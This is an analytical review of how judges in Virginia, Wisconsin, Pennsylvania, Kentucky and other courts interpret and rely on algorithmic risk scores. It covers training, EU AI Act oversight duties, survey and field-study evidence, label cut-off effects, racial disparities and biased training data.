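When a court says it has trained its judges, it could mean that they learned to operate the tool, to read probabilities, or to recognise the tool's errors through practice. A judge could have one of these skills without the others.

Training in operating a tool covers what its scales mean, where the results appear and what the rules allow. The best experiment on such training with judges is Mehmood and colleagues' trial in Pakistan, although the tool involved, JudgeGPT, is a legal assistant rather than a risk score. Training changed how often judges used JudgeGPT and what they used it for.

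This kind of training can also set expectations about disagreement. According to Bradley's opinion, Wisconsin's corrections department told its staff to expect to disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and encouraged them to override it where appropriate. This makes disagreement acceptable but doesn't help staff identify which predictions to override.

Training in probability would teach judges that a COMPAS decile is a rank, and that "high risk" can describe someone who is about as likely to reoffend as not. Judges may need this training, because research cited by Cao and colleagues found that patients, journalists and doctors all misread health statistics without realising it. Presenting figures as frequencies has reduced some of these errors, including the tendency to ignore how common something is. Displaying risk as frequencies might therefore replace some of the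 training, and it would reach judges who never attend a course. Neither would show a judge that a particular score had missed an important fact.

Practice with feedback comes closest to teaching judges when to distrust a risk score. A judge would decide a series of old cases with the score on the screen and learn after each one whether the person had reoffended. Some evidence suggests that people learn from such practice. In a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, lay people predicted reoffending almost as accurately as COMPAS (62% against 65%). Other researchers later argued that the experiment's design had helped people learn as they went along and may have raised their accuracy. But those participants were making their own predictions, so the result doesn't show that feedback teaches people when to distrust a score.

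In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, the group that received feedback with graphical warnings became more sceptical of the better advice. One possible reason is that a single outcome is a poor test of a probability. If one person with a 90% risk estimate stays out of trouble, that is little reason to distrust the model. Better feedback would cover many similar cases and point out facts the model had missed.

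Judges are unlikely to learn from their ordinary work how accurate a high-risk label is, since outcomes can take years to emerge. Even a judge who learned the outcomes of 50 high-risk defendants would know the label's accuracy only roughly. If the true rearrest rate were 55%, the rate among her 50 defendants could easily fall anywhere from 41% to 69% by chance.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) proposes another kind of feedback. The researchers found that small formulas could reproduce many of judges' decisions, though the formulas differed between judges. They suggest using these implicit rules in judicial training. A judge could then see, without waiting years for outcomes, that she treats a missed court date much more severely than her colleagues do, for example. This would reveal inconsistency but not which judge is right, and the researchers say that steering judges towards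 better rules would require data on outcomes. They have not tested the training.

None of the experiments described here taught judges to interpret uncertain risk scores and then measured whether the judges relied on them more appropriately. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice and how their responses vary between individuals and settings. Field experiments are scarce. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) identified only one experimental evaluation of an automated decision system with full public results, and it tested how risk scores, not training, affected judges' decisions.

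A useful experiment on training would have to include both accurate and misleading scores. If trained judges rely less on both, the training has only made them more sceptical. The training has worked if it widens the gap between how often they follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. In the skin cancer experiment, that gap was close to zero.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make both awareness and training legal duties. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, decide not to follow it and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

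The Act's list of high-risk uses includes certain tools that help law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending, and tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law to them. A risk score used at sentencing would probably fall under one of these, depending on who uses it and how.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including those in law enforcement and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

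Neither article specifies what the training must contain or requires evidence that it improves decisions. A court might therefore try to comply with a short course on operating the tool and a written notice about automation bias. The notice would resemble the Wisconsin warnings, which did not change bail decisions even when written in plain language.

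## What judges say about risk scores, their training and their time

Few judges seem to have had much training in interpreting risk scores, at least where researchers have asked. But many of the judges they asked say they rely mainly on their own experience or ignore the scores, so a lack of training doesn't always lead to deference to the scores. Time pressure is harder to measure, because caseloads don't show how long judges spend on each case.

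### A survey of judges in Virginia

Since 2002, Virginia has used a worksheet called the Nonviolent Risk Assessment (NVRA) alongside its sentencing guidelines for drug, larceny and fraud cases. The worksheet adds up points for facts such as age, sex and prior felony convictions. If the total is below a cut-off, the NVRA recommends an alternative to the prison or jail term in the guidelines, such as supervised probation. Otherwise, the guidelines' recommendation stands.

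For *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) surveyed Virginia's circuit judges, who handle the state's felony cases and use risk scores. They mailed an anonymous questionnaire to all 161 judges between November 2017 and January 2018, and 85 (52.8%) replied.

| Topic | Judges' answers |
|---|---|
| Whether sentences for these crimes should reflect the risk of reoffending | About 80% said yes |
| Familiarity with the NVRA | About 80% were familiar or very familiar with it |
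| How often they consider its result | About half always or almost always, and a third usually |
| What they rely on | About half relied equally on the NVRA and their own experience, and a third mainly on experience |
| Local alternatives to prison, such as drug treatment | About 70% called them less than adequate, and another 5% virtually non-existent |

Some judges were much more hostile than average. One said they paid very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." The judges who didn't reply may also have known or cared less about the NVRA.

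Judges who rely equally on the NVRA and experience could be giving the NVRA too much or too little weight, depending on the label. When the state's sentencing commission checked the instrument in 2012, 12% of low-risk drug offenders had a new felony conviction within three years, compared with 44% of higher-risk ones. Among larceny and fraud offenders, the figures were 19% and 38%. So the low-risk label was fairly dependable, but most people labeled higher-risk had no new felony conviction in that time.

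Judges probably didn't learn this from their training. Garrett and Monahan asked the commission for its NVRA training material and received two slides from a 26-slide presentation for new judges. The slides briefly explained what the NVRA was and said that alternative sentences were possible and that judges didn't have to follow the recommendation. Judges received no further training on it.

This makes it less reassuring that 80% called themselves familiar with the NVRA. About 8,400 offenders were eligible for it in the 2016 fiscal year, or roughly one a week for each judge. A judge who saw the form every week could know it well without knowing how often its labels were wrong.

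Garrett and Monahan also describe a small, unrepresentative survey of 137 judges in 37 states by Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt. Many thought their own judgment was more accurate than a risk instrument. They were also more willing to use one to release low-risk people than to imprison high-risk people, the opposite of what the judge in the hypothetical does. In another survey, about juvenile courts in four states, half of the judges and probation officers said they frequently overrode the recommendations of such tools, which the researchers blamed partly on a lack of training.

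A judge may also pass a strict sentence because she has no good alternative, whatever she thinks of the score. Three-quarters of the Virginia judges said that more treatment programmes and other alternatives would change how they sentenced. One reported a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview.

### Training in other kinds of AI

Recent surveys have asked about AI in general, mostly chatbots and legal research tools. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 responses. Of the respondents, 45.5% said that court administrators had not provided AI training, and 15.7% weren't sure. Three-quarters of those offered training attended, so about 29% of respondents had received this training.

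These figures are only indirect evidence about risk scores. A course on chatbots might cover invented case citations but not probabilities. The sample also included 31 bankruptcy judges, who don't sentence anyone. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that under 5% used AI to inform or make decisions.

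State courts, which handle most American criminal cases, don't appear to do better. The National Center for State Courts knew of no state court system that required AI training for judicial officers, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

The international figures are lower still. In a 2023 survey by UNESCO (2024), 44% of "judicial operators" already used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided AI training. The share with training alone could be smaller. The respondents included prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges, and numbered more than 500 from 96 countries, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems by Judiciary* (2024). Courts may have introduced more training since the survey.

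### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool

Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. It gives each person a score from 0 to 18, based on facts such as age and prior convictions, and sorts them into low, typical and high risk. Judges see neither the score nor the category. A small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" if the person is low or high risk, and "NA" if the person is typical risk. "Additional Information" suggests ordering a report on the person's background, which might help the judge decide whether an alternative sentence is suitable.

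For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about the instrument, including 15 criminal court judges as well as probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. The commission's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

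The most common reason was that judges didn't find the instrument useful. They already had habits, such as ordering a report after every trial or almost never ordering one. Nearly half didn't find the reports helpful, because in many counties the reports contained only what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. The commission had also removed much of what might have interested judges. An earlier version included the risk score and how it compared with other people's, but the commission dropped this after years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias.

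Many judges also knew very little about the instrument. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic began just as the instrument was being introduced. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. Another didn't believe the county used such an instrument and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Judicial education had wider problems too. One judge was attending an online training session while talking to Pruss.

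Distrust of the instrument mattered less. About half of the judges worried that it ignored a defendant's humanity, and some worried about racial bias, but they usually raised these concerns later in the interview. Four judges vocally supported other risk tools, but only one of the four regularly consulted this instrument.

Of the 86 judges Pruss approached, 15 agreed to an interview, so they may not be typical. She thinks they probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues, some of whom declined because they knew too little. Pruss has also campaigned against the use of such technology, but the commission, which had built the instrument, had no obvious reason to understate its effect.

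An untrained judge who does notice the box could still misread it. One judge told Pruss that people know it comes from "the risk tool", so the words "Additional Information" might raise concerns about how dangerous the defendant is. But low-risk defendants get the same words. A judge who didn't know this could mistake a recommendation meant to help a low-risk defendant for a warning about him.

Whether untrained judges neglect a risk score or defer to it probably depends partly on how the result is presented. Two words on a crowded form are much easier to overlook than a COMPAS chart with a long bar under the word "High". Some Pennsylvania counties do include a more detailed risk assessment in their background reports. A chief probation officer in one of them told Pruss that the department had done little to teach judges how to interpret it, and that many didn't understand how it applied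 to their work. These judges are closer to the one in the hypothetical, because they receive a risk assessment they don't know how to read.

### How busy judges are

Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, shows how many bail decisions a large court system makes. In 2018, a federal appeals court refused to make the county's judges explain in writing why they denied release. According to Garrett and Monahan, the court said the Constitution did not require "50,000 written opinions per year". The county has since changed its bail rules so that most people accused of minor offences no longer need a hearing, but *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* reports that magistrates still hold tens of thousands of bail hearings a year in the more serious misdemeanour cases.

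We can't tell from these numbers how long each hearing lasts. Spending ten minutes on each of 50,000 decisions would take about 8,300 hours a year, or roughly the working time of five people. A county could handle this caseload without rushing if it had enough magistrates, but each defendant might get only a minute or two if it had too few.

Some Harris County magistrates responded to individual details despite the number of cases. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions didn't follow any simple formula that fitted that magistrate's other decisions. The researchers checked a sample of these against hearing records and other documents. Every decision in the sample involved errors in the data, charges outside the county or details of the case that the magistrate had mentioned. The check doesn't show how many other details the magistrates missed.

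Virginia's circuit judges each had far fewer criminal cases. The state's sentencing commission received 23,713 guideline worksheets in the 2016 fiscal year, an average of about 147 per judge, or three a week. Judges still complained about time when Garrett and Monahan asked them about a possible new rule requiring a written reason whenever a judge refused an alternative sentence to someone the NVRA rated as low risk. Six in ten thought the rule would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed it. One said that explaining the decision would take 3 to 10 minutes per sentencing and slow down the courts.

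The extra work would have been small. Judges refused an alternative sentence to 1,963 low-risk offenders that year, or about 12 per judge. At 3 to 10 minutes each, the explanations would have taken the average judge about 40 minutes to 2 hours a year. Some judges would have had more of these cases, but lack of time can't fully explain the opposition. Judges may also have disliked having to justify themselves.

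Time pressure could push judges away from a tool as well as towards it. In Pennsylvania, following the recommendation means waiting for a report, which can take 60 days or more. One judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Virginia's proposed rule would have had the opposite effect, because judges could have followed a low-risk recommendation more quickly than they could have explained why they rejected it.

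### The argument for giving judges more time

In *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (2017), Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, and Rachlinski, a law professor with a doctorate in psychology, argue that courts should reduce time pressure. They think judges with heavy caseloads rely on quick, intuitive judgments, and that bias enters their decisions mainly through these. They suggest appointing more judges, giving every judge a law clerk and having judges make fewer rulings on the spot.

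Their evidence on time pressure comes mostly from outside the courtroom. They cite an experiment in which people relied more on intuition under time pressure, and research showing that people judge others less carefully when their minds are busy. They also cite a law review article on stress and bias in immigration courts, and say that many judges they have studied admit that time pressure leads to worse decisions. None of this evidence compares how judges decide the same case with more or less time. Judges are well placed to know that they feel rushed, but they can't easily tell how they would have decided with another half hour.

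Other findings by Wistrich and Rachlinski suggest that extra time might not be enough. They describe a test with three short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Florida trial judges solved an average of only 1.23 of the three puzzles, although the arithmetic is easy. In another experiment, having judges explain their decisions in writing did not protect them from anchoring. A judge with more time could therefore spend it justifying her first impression instead of checking whether it was right.

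### What judges may not notice about themselves

A judge's sincere denial that a score influenced her, like that of the sentencing judge in *Loomis*, is weak evidence that it didn't. Wistrich and Rachlinski describe an experiment in which administrative law judges decided how much to award a woman for mental anguish after her employer fired her. All of them read that she had seen a similar case on television, and half also read that the award in that case was $415,300. The median award was $50,000 among judges who saw the number and $6,250 among those who didn't.

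The researchers asked a separate group of appellate judges about the testimony that contained the number. All said it was inadmissible, but 87% said admitting it would have been a harmless error. These judges badly underestimated the number's effect on other judges, and they might be no better at recognising such an effect on themselves.

In another experiment, judges gave a sentence of about nine years when asked to answer in years, but 63 months, or just over five years, when asked in months. A judge surveyed about what influences her sentences would be unlikely to mention the unit of time.

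Judges may also see themselves as more independent or more skilled than their colleagues. Nine of the 15 judges in Pruss's study said, without being asked, that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven said their sentencing was better than other judges'.

Self-reports could exaggerate a score's influence too. A Virginia judge might say she always considers the NVRA because it is in the official paperwork, even if she chose the sentence before looking at it. In 2016, judges gave alternative sentences to only 42% of the people the NVRA rated low risk, although most judges in the later survey said they usually or always considered its result.

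The Pennsylvania judges' accounts are easier to believe. Several were embarrassed to admit that they knew nothing about the instrument, so they had little reason to make this up, and the commission's analysis supports them. It is much harder to trust a judge's account of how a score she did read affected her. Court records can help by showing whether sentences and bail decisions changed when judges began to receive scores.

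## What happened when courts adopted risk scores

Court records show that judges changed some decisions in response to risk scores but rejected many of the accompanying recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance, which is probably right for the average case in the courts studied. But in the three courts with the most detailed evidence, judges saw no measure of how uncertain each prediction was, and they could have deferred to uncertain predictions without this showing up in the average.

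### Felony sentences in Virginia

Virginia introduced the NVRA across the state in July 2002, hoping to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison and jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared sentences before and after that date. Sentences could have changed for other reasons, so they also tracked defendants who weren't eligible for the NVRA, such as people convicted of assault. If only the eligible defendants' sentences changed, the NVRA would be the likely cause.

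Stevenson and Doleac had no scores for defendants sentenced before these courts adopted the NVRA, so they estimated the scores from facts such as age, offence and criminal record. They left out six court circuits that had already tried an earlier version of the tool. Once judges had the NVRA, sentences grew about 10% longer for the fifth of defendants with the highest estimated scores and about 7% shorter for the fifth with the lowest. The average sentence did not change.

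The longer sentences are surprising, because the NVRA could only recommend leniency. The cover page of the sentencing worksheets has a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which a probation officer or prosecutor ticks for low-risk offenders, but it has no box for high-risk offenders. Judges, or prosecutors negotiating guilty pleas, seem to have treated an unticked box as a warning.

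When the box was ticked, judges followed the recommendation only 44% of the time. Age explains some of their other departures from the score. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while five or more previous terms in prison or jail add only 9. Judges were reluctant to punish young people for their age. The study's *Online Appendix* (2023) shows that defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence. The NVRA still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but full compliance would have raised it by 15 percentage points. Judges may have believed young defendants' scores and still thought the defendants less to blame.

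Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the NVRA reduced reoffending. They estimated that new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, although in some versions of the analysis this could be due to chance. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

The NVRA wasn't accurate enough to justify giving it much weight. Its AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, and a more complex model the researchers built from more information reached only 0.59. The changes of 7% to 10% in sentence length could therefore be a reasonable response to a weak prediction.

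Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges didn't find them useful. If judges had grown more deferential, the scores' influence should have increased. The decline is weaker evidence about deference to a high-risk label, because the recommendation that judges were ignoring was for leniency.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to 2019, the judge received a PSA report for even-numbered cases and decided the others without one. Each report recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases a person on a signed promise to return. The PSA was calculated for every case, so the researchers could also see what it would have recommended in the cases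 decided without it.

The trial covered 1,891 cases. Their counts show how often the judge required cash bail:

| PSA recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

In the study by Imai and colleagues, when the judge saw the PSA's recommendations, cash bail became more common where the PSA recommended it and less common where it didn't. Agreement with the PSA rose from 70% to 76%, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006 on a simple test of the counts). The two changes in cash bail cancelled out, so the same number of people in each group (705) received a signature bond. Imai and colleagues' conclusion that the recommendations had little impact on decisions is therefore true only of the totals.

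Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time. In these counts, however, 70% is how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge had not seen. A judge who gave the same number of signature bonds at random would have matched the PSA's recommendations about 57% of the time, because the judge gave, and the PSA recommended, signature bonds in most cases. A high rate of agreement is therefore not evidence of over-reliance.

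A better measure is how often seeing the recommendation changed the decision. The judge disagreed with the PSA in about 30 of every 100 cases without the recommendation, and in 5 to 6 fewer with it. If the recommendation never pushed the judge away from the PSA's answer, it changed the judge's decision in about 19% of the cases where they would have disagreed, though the true figure could be from 5% to 32%. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, lay people switched in 23% of disagreements. The laboratory and courtroom results are much more alike on this measure than when we compare a "follow rate" of 70% with the 7.6% of predictions that lay people changed.

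The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate. One kind of mistake is to give a signature bond to someone who then commits a new offence. This happened in 22.4% of cases without the PSA and 21.3% with it.

The opposite mistake, unnecessary cash bail, is harder to count, because nobody can observe how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment makes a comparison possible, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new offence on a signature bond. If a larger share of one group received a signature bond and committed no new offence, a smaller share of that group must have faced cash bail unnecessarily. That share was 52.4% without the PSA and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary cash bail was about 0.7 percentage points less common when the judge had the PSA. Both differences are small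 enough to be due to chance.

Following the PSA more closely would probably not have helped. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Imai and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, with more unnecessary cash bail. A judge who rejects half of the PSA's cash bail recommendations isn't necessarily careless.

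The trial may understate the influence of a tool that judges see every day. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* points out that only one judge took part and received the report in only half of the cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a report that is often missing. The judge might also have learned what the PSA tends to recommend and applied that knowledge to the cases without a report, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups.

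### Bail judges who override their tool

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention. It recommended detaining about 16 of every 100 defendants, and about 17 of every 100 stayed in jail. Only about 7 of every 100 were in both groups, so the tool had recommended releasing more than half of the people who stayed in jail.

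Some judges may override a tool because they are more lenient than its designers, even if they agree about who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, for example, they estimated how many of the 83 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested if released, and compared that with the number among the 83 the judge released. Some of the low-scoring defendants had been in jail, so their outcomes were unknown. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from the records of judges who released almost everyone.

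On average, judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The one judge in ten who did better than the tool overrode it about as often as the others. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances. The other judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of trouble. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Most of the judges relied on the tool too little.

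These judges also worked fast. They usually decided from a short written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes. The defendant appeared by video, and the prosecutor was almost never there. Yet 54% of the people whom the tool recommended detaining went free before trial. That figure would probably be much lower if haste alone made judges accept a high-risk label.

The 54% figure should be treated with some caution, because Angelova and colleagues counted anyone who got out before trial as released. If a judge responded to a high score by setting cash bail and the defendant paid it, the judge would appear to have overridden the tool. Some of these overrides may therefore be compromises, like those of the participants in Agudo and colleagues' experiment who chose "medium" when the AI was wrong.

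The report also made the scores easy to check because it listed the defendant's charges and criminal history beside them. Judges who have to search a long file might override a label less often. Nobody compared the judges who used this report with others who had more time.

The study shows that judges can override a tool badly even after training in how its scoring works. Because all of the judges had received this training, the study can't show what difference it made.

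### What happens at the cut-off for a label

A judge who weighs risk alone should treat two defendants almost identically if their scores differ by one point. Researchers can test this by comparing defendants just above and below the cut-off at which a label or recommendation changes. If decisions change sharply there, the label or recommendation is having an effect that the small difference in risk can't explain.

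| Decision | What changes at the cut-off | Effect on people just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, nonviolent felonies | No recommendation for an alternative sentence | Incarceration up 6 points, sentences about 23% longer |
| Virginia, sex offences | Top of the guideline range rises by 50% | Incarceration up 6 points, sentences about 34% longer |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Recommendation changes from release to detention | Release down by nearly 14 points |

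Stevenson and Doleac checked whether officials had nudged people across the Virginia cut-offs by adjusting their points. They found no sign of this, and people on the two sides had similar ages, records and guideline sentences. In months, the difference for nonviolent offenders was about 1.75, when the average sentence was between 10 and 11 months. (The percentage is larger than these figures imply because it gives less weight to very long sentences.)

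Pass-through is the share of cases in which changing the score changes the decision. Among people near the cut-off, it was about 6% for incarceration in Virginia and 14% for release in the mid-Atlantic city, assuming every change went in the expected direction. Most of these people would therefore have had the same outcome with either label.

These jumps are the best evidence from working courts that judges give labels more weight than the underlying risk warrants. But judges' belief in the labels is only one possible cause. In Virginia, judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and an alternative sentence falls within the guidelines when the box is ticked. Some judges may therefore have chosen a sentence within the guidelines to avoid writing an explanation.

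A judge who sees only the label also can't tell whether a defendant is close to the cut-off. People above the cut-off reoffend more often as a group, so it makes sense to treat a defendant in that group more strictly when the exact score is unknown. Much of the fault then lies with the designers, who reduced a detailed score to two categories. But the judges could have found the exact score. Virginia's worksheets gave it a few pages after the cover sheet, and the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had all the information they needed to calculate it.

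### Recommendations as protection from blame

Kentucky's bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, which allowed Albright to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a lenient recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant later commits a crime.

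Virginia's judges told Stevenson and Doleac much the same thing. The state has a separate tool for sex offenders, which can only raise the top of the guideline range. But after the state introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences fell by about 24%. The researchers think a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient but feared a public backlash. They don't think judges learned from the tool that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had believed, because it ranked offenders without giving probabilities.

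The same fear could make judges defer to a high-risk label. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The tool was presumably no more accurate then, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. It looks like the judges deferred because they feared blame, and a study that averaged over several years could easily miss this.

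Detaining someone because of a high-risk score, as a way to protect oneself, differs from automation bias because the judge may have read the whole file and doubted the score. A course on probability would not address that motive, but a yellow flag might give the judge an excuse to disagree with the score.

### The same label for Black and white defendants

Albright (2023) found that judges in Kentucky overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. As a result, the recommendations widened the racial gap in lenient bail among defendants with the same score. A tool that scores everyone fairly can therefore still increase inequality, because judges may follow its lenient recommendations more often for one group than for another.

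The Intercept (2020) reports that a 2019 Kentucky study found a similar pattern with the "moderate" label. Judges more often overrode it to set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, who co-wrote the Virginia study, told the outlet that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants, but for Black defendants "it was interpreted as a signal of higher risk."

Virginia's records fit this pattern too. The *Online Appendix* reports that Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence, even after adjusting for differences between judges. The researchers found no evidence that the NVRA widened racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where the low-risk label had the most influence. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient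 towards white defendants with high scores.

This makes override rates a less reliable sign of judges' independence. A judge who sets cash bail for a Black defendant with a moderate score has overridden the recommendation, but she may have done so because she thought the label conveyed more risk than it did. Her decision would still count as evidence against over-reliance.

### Does this rule out over-reliance?

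Dyevre and Shahvaroughi base their conclusion on the high override rates in Virginia, Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city, the null result of the Dane County trial, and the declining use of Virginia's scores. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which risk tools reduced incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. That ratio would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis rated its evidence as weak.

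The strongest evidence that judges resist high-risk labels comes from the mid-Atlantic city, where judges rejected recommendations to detain. In many of Virginia's overrides, judges instead jailed offenders rated low-risk. Those judges may simply be strict, so their overrides don't show that they would resist a high-risk label.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their review was not systematic and that the best studies cover only a few tools in a few, mostly American courts. They also mention research on automation bias in which workload affected how people responded to advice. None of these court studies measured how judges' reliance on a score changed with their workload.

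The mid-Atlantic city's records might make such a test possible. Its bail court runs day and night, and about 60 judges rotate through it. Researchers could compare busy and quiet shifts to see whether judges followed a larger share of the tool's recommendations to detain when they had more cases. They would have to compare defendants with similar scores and charges, because defendants on a Saturday night probably differ from those on a Tuesday morning.

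There is even less evidence on how judges respond to uncertainty. Virginia's tool gave judges a ticked or empty box and a score that ranked offenders, with no probability of reoffending. The Dane County judge saw the PSA's scores, its violence flag and a recommendation. The mid-Atlantic judges saw their tool's two scores, the recommendation and the facts behind it. None of this information showed how much data a prediction was based on. These studies therefore can't show whether judges would heed a warning about uncertainty or, as in the hypothetical, accept a high-risk prediction despite one.

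They also can't show whether judges rely too much on the least certain predictions. Suppose a judge and a tool disagree in 300 cases, and she switches to the tool's answer in 60 of them, or 20%. If all 60 were among the 100 cases in which the tool was least certain, she followed it in 60% of those cases and in none of the others. A judge could plausibly behave this way, because cases that are hard for a tool are often hard for her as well. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people switched to the system's answer most often when they said they were guessing.

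Researchers could look for this pattern in existing records by estimating how much data lay behind each prediction, then comparing the jump at the cut-off for common and unusual kinds of defendant. If the jump were just as large for the unusual defendants, whom the tool's developers had barely studied, judges would be giving these predictions as much weight as better-supported ones.

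## How biased data can turn into a harsher sentence

Biased data can lead to a harsher sentence when it makes a prediction wrong and the wrong prediction changes the judge's decision. Biased data easily produces wrong predictions, but their effect on decisions is less certain, because judges and other officials often correct for wrong scores, at least when they can see the right facts elsewhere. It would be much harder for them to correct errors that don't show up in the case file, such as those that arise when police catch one group's crimes more often than another's.

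### Too few people like the defendant

Sargeant and colleagues suggest that the prediction in the hypothetical may be unreliable because the training data include too few people from the offender's group. A small sample makes an estimate noisier. If a group's true reoffending rate is 40%, a developer with records on only 25 members could easily estimate anything from 21% to 59%.

Noise can increase the number of high-risk labels even though it is about as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it. Suppose 900 people in a group belong below the threshold for the label and 100 belong above it, and noise puts 10% of each on the wrong side. Then 90 people wrongly receive the label and 10 wrongly avoid it, so the number of labels rises from 100 to 180. If most of the group belonged above the threshold, noise would reduce the number of labels.

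When a group makes up a small share of the data, the model's estimates for that group can also mainly reflect the majority. Suppose 50% of men with a certain record reoffend, compared with 30% of women with the same record, and the model doesn't use sex as an input. If the data contain 9,000 of these men and 1,000 of these women, the model will estimate 48% for everyone with that record, which is 2 points too low for the men and 18 points too high for the women. With equal numbers, it would estimate 40%, which is 10 points too low for the men and 10 points too high for the women. Adding more women would reduce the error for women but wouldn't eliminate it unless the model also used sex or something closely related to it.

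A warning based on the amount of data could miss this second error, because 10,000 cases support the estimate of 48%. The error could also help the underrepresented group. If the women had reoffended more often than the men, the model would have underestimated their risk.

Sometimes records omit the fact that distinguishes a group. West Yorkshire Police acknowledges in its risk tool policy that women's offending follows different patterns from men's, and that gender-based violence is one cause of women's offending. Sargeant and colleagues infer that a model trained on men and women together may misestimate women's risk if its inputs don't capture coercion. A judge may be able to correct this if a defence lawyer tells her that a violent partner forced the defendant to take part in the crime.

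### When police catch some people's crimes more often

Developers want to predict reoffending, but they usually have to use rearrest or a new conviction instead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that many crimes go unreported, and that the gap between recorded and actual crime can vary with local law enforcement resources. If the gap differs between two equally dangerous groups, label bias can make one look riskier than the other.

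Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and that each of them commits one offence. Police detect 40% of the offences in the first group and 60% in the second:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Share of offences that police detect | 40% | 60% |
| People with a recorded offence | 120 | 180 |
| Recorded reoffending rate | 12% | 18% |
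| High-risk label if the cut-off is 15% | No | Yes |

Only the second group gets the label, which is unjust because the first group deserves it just as much. The model underestimates the second group's danger, estimating it at 18% when the true rate is 30%. Label bias can also exaggerate danger if police arrest enough people who have done nothing wrong.

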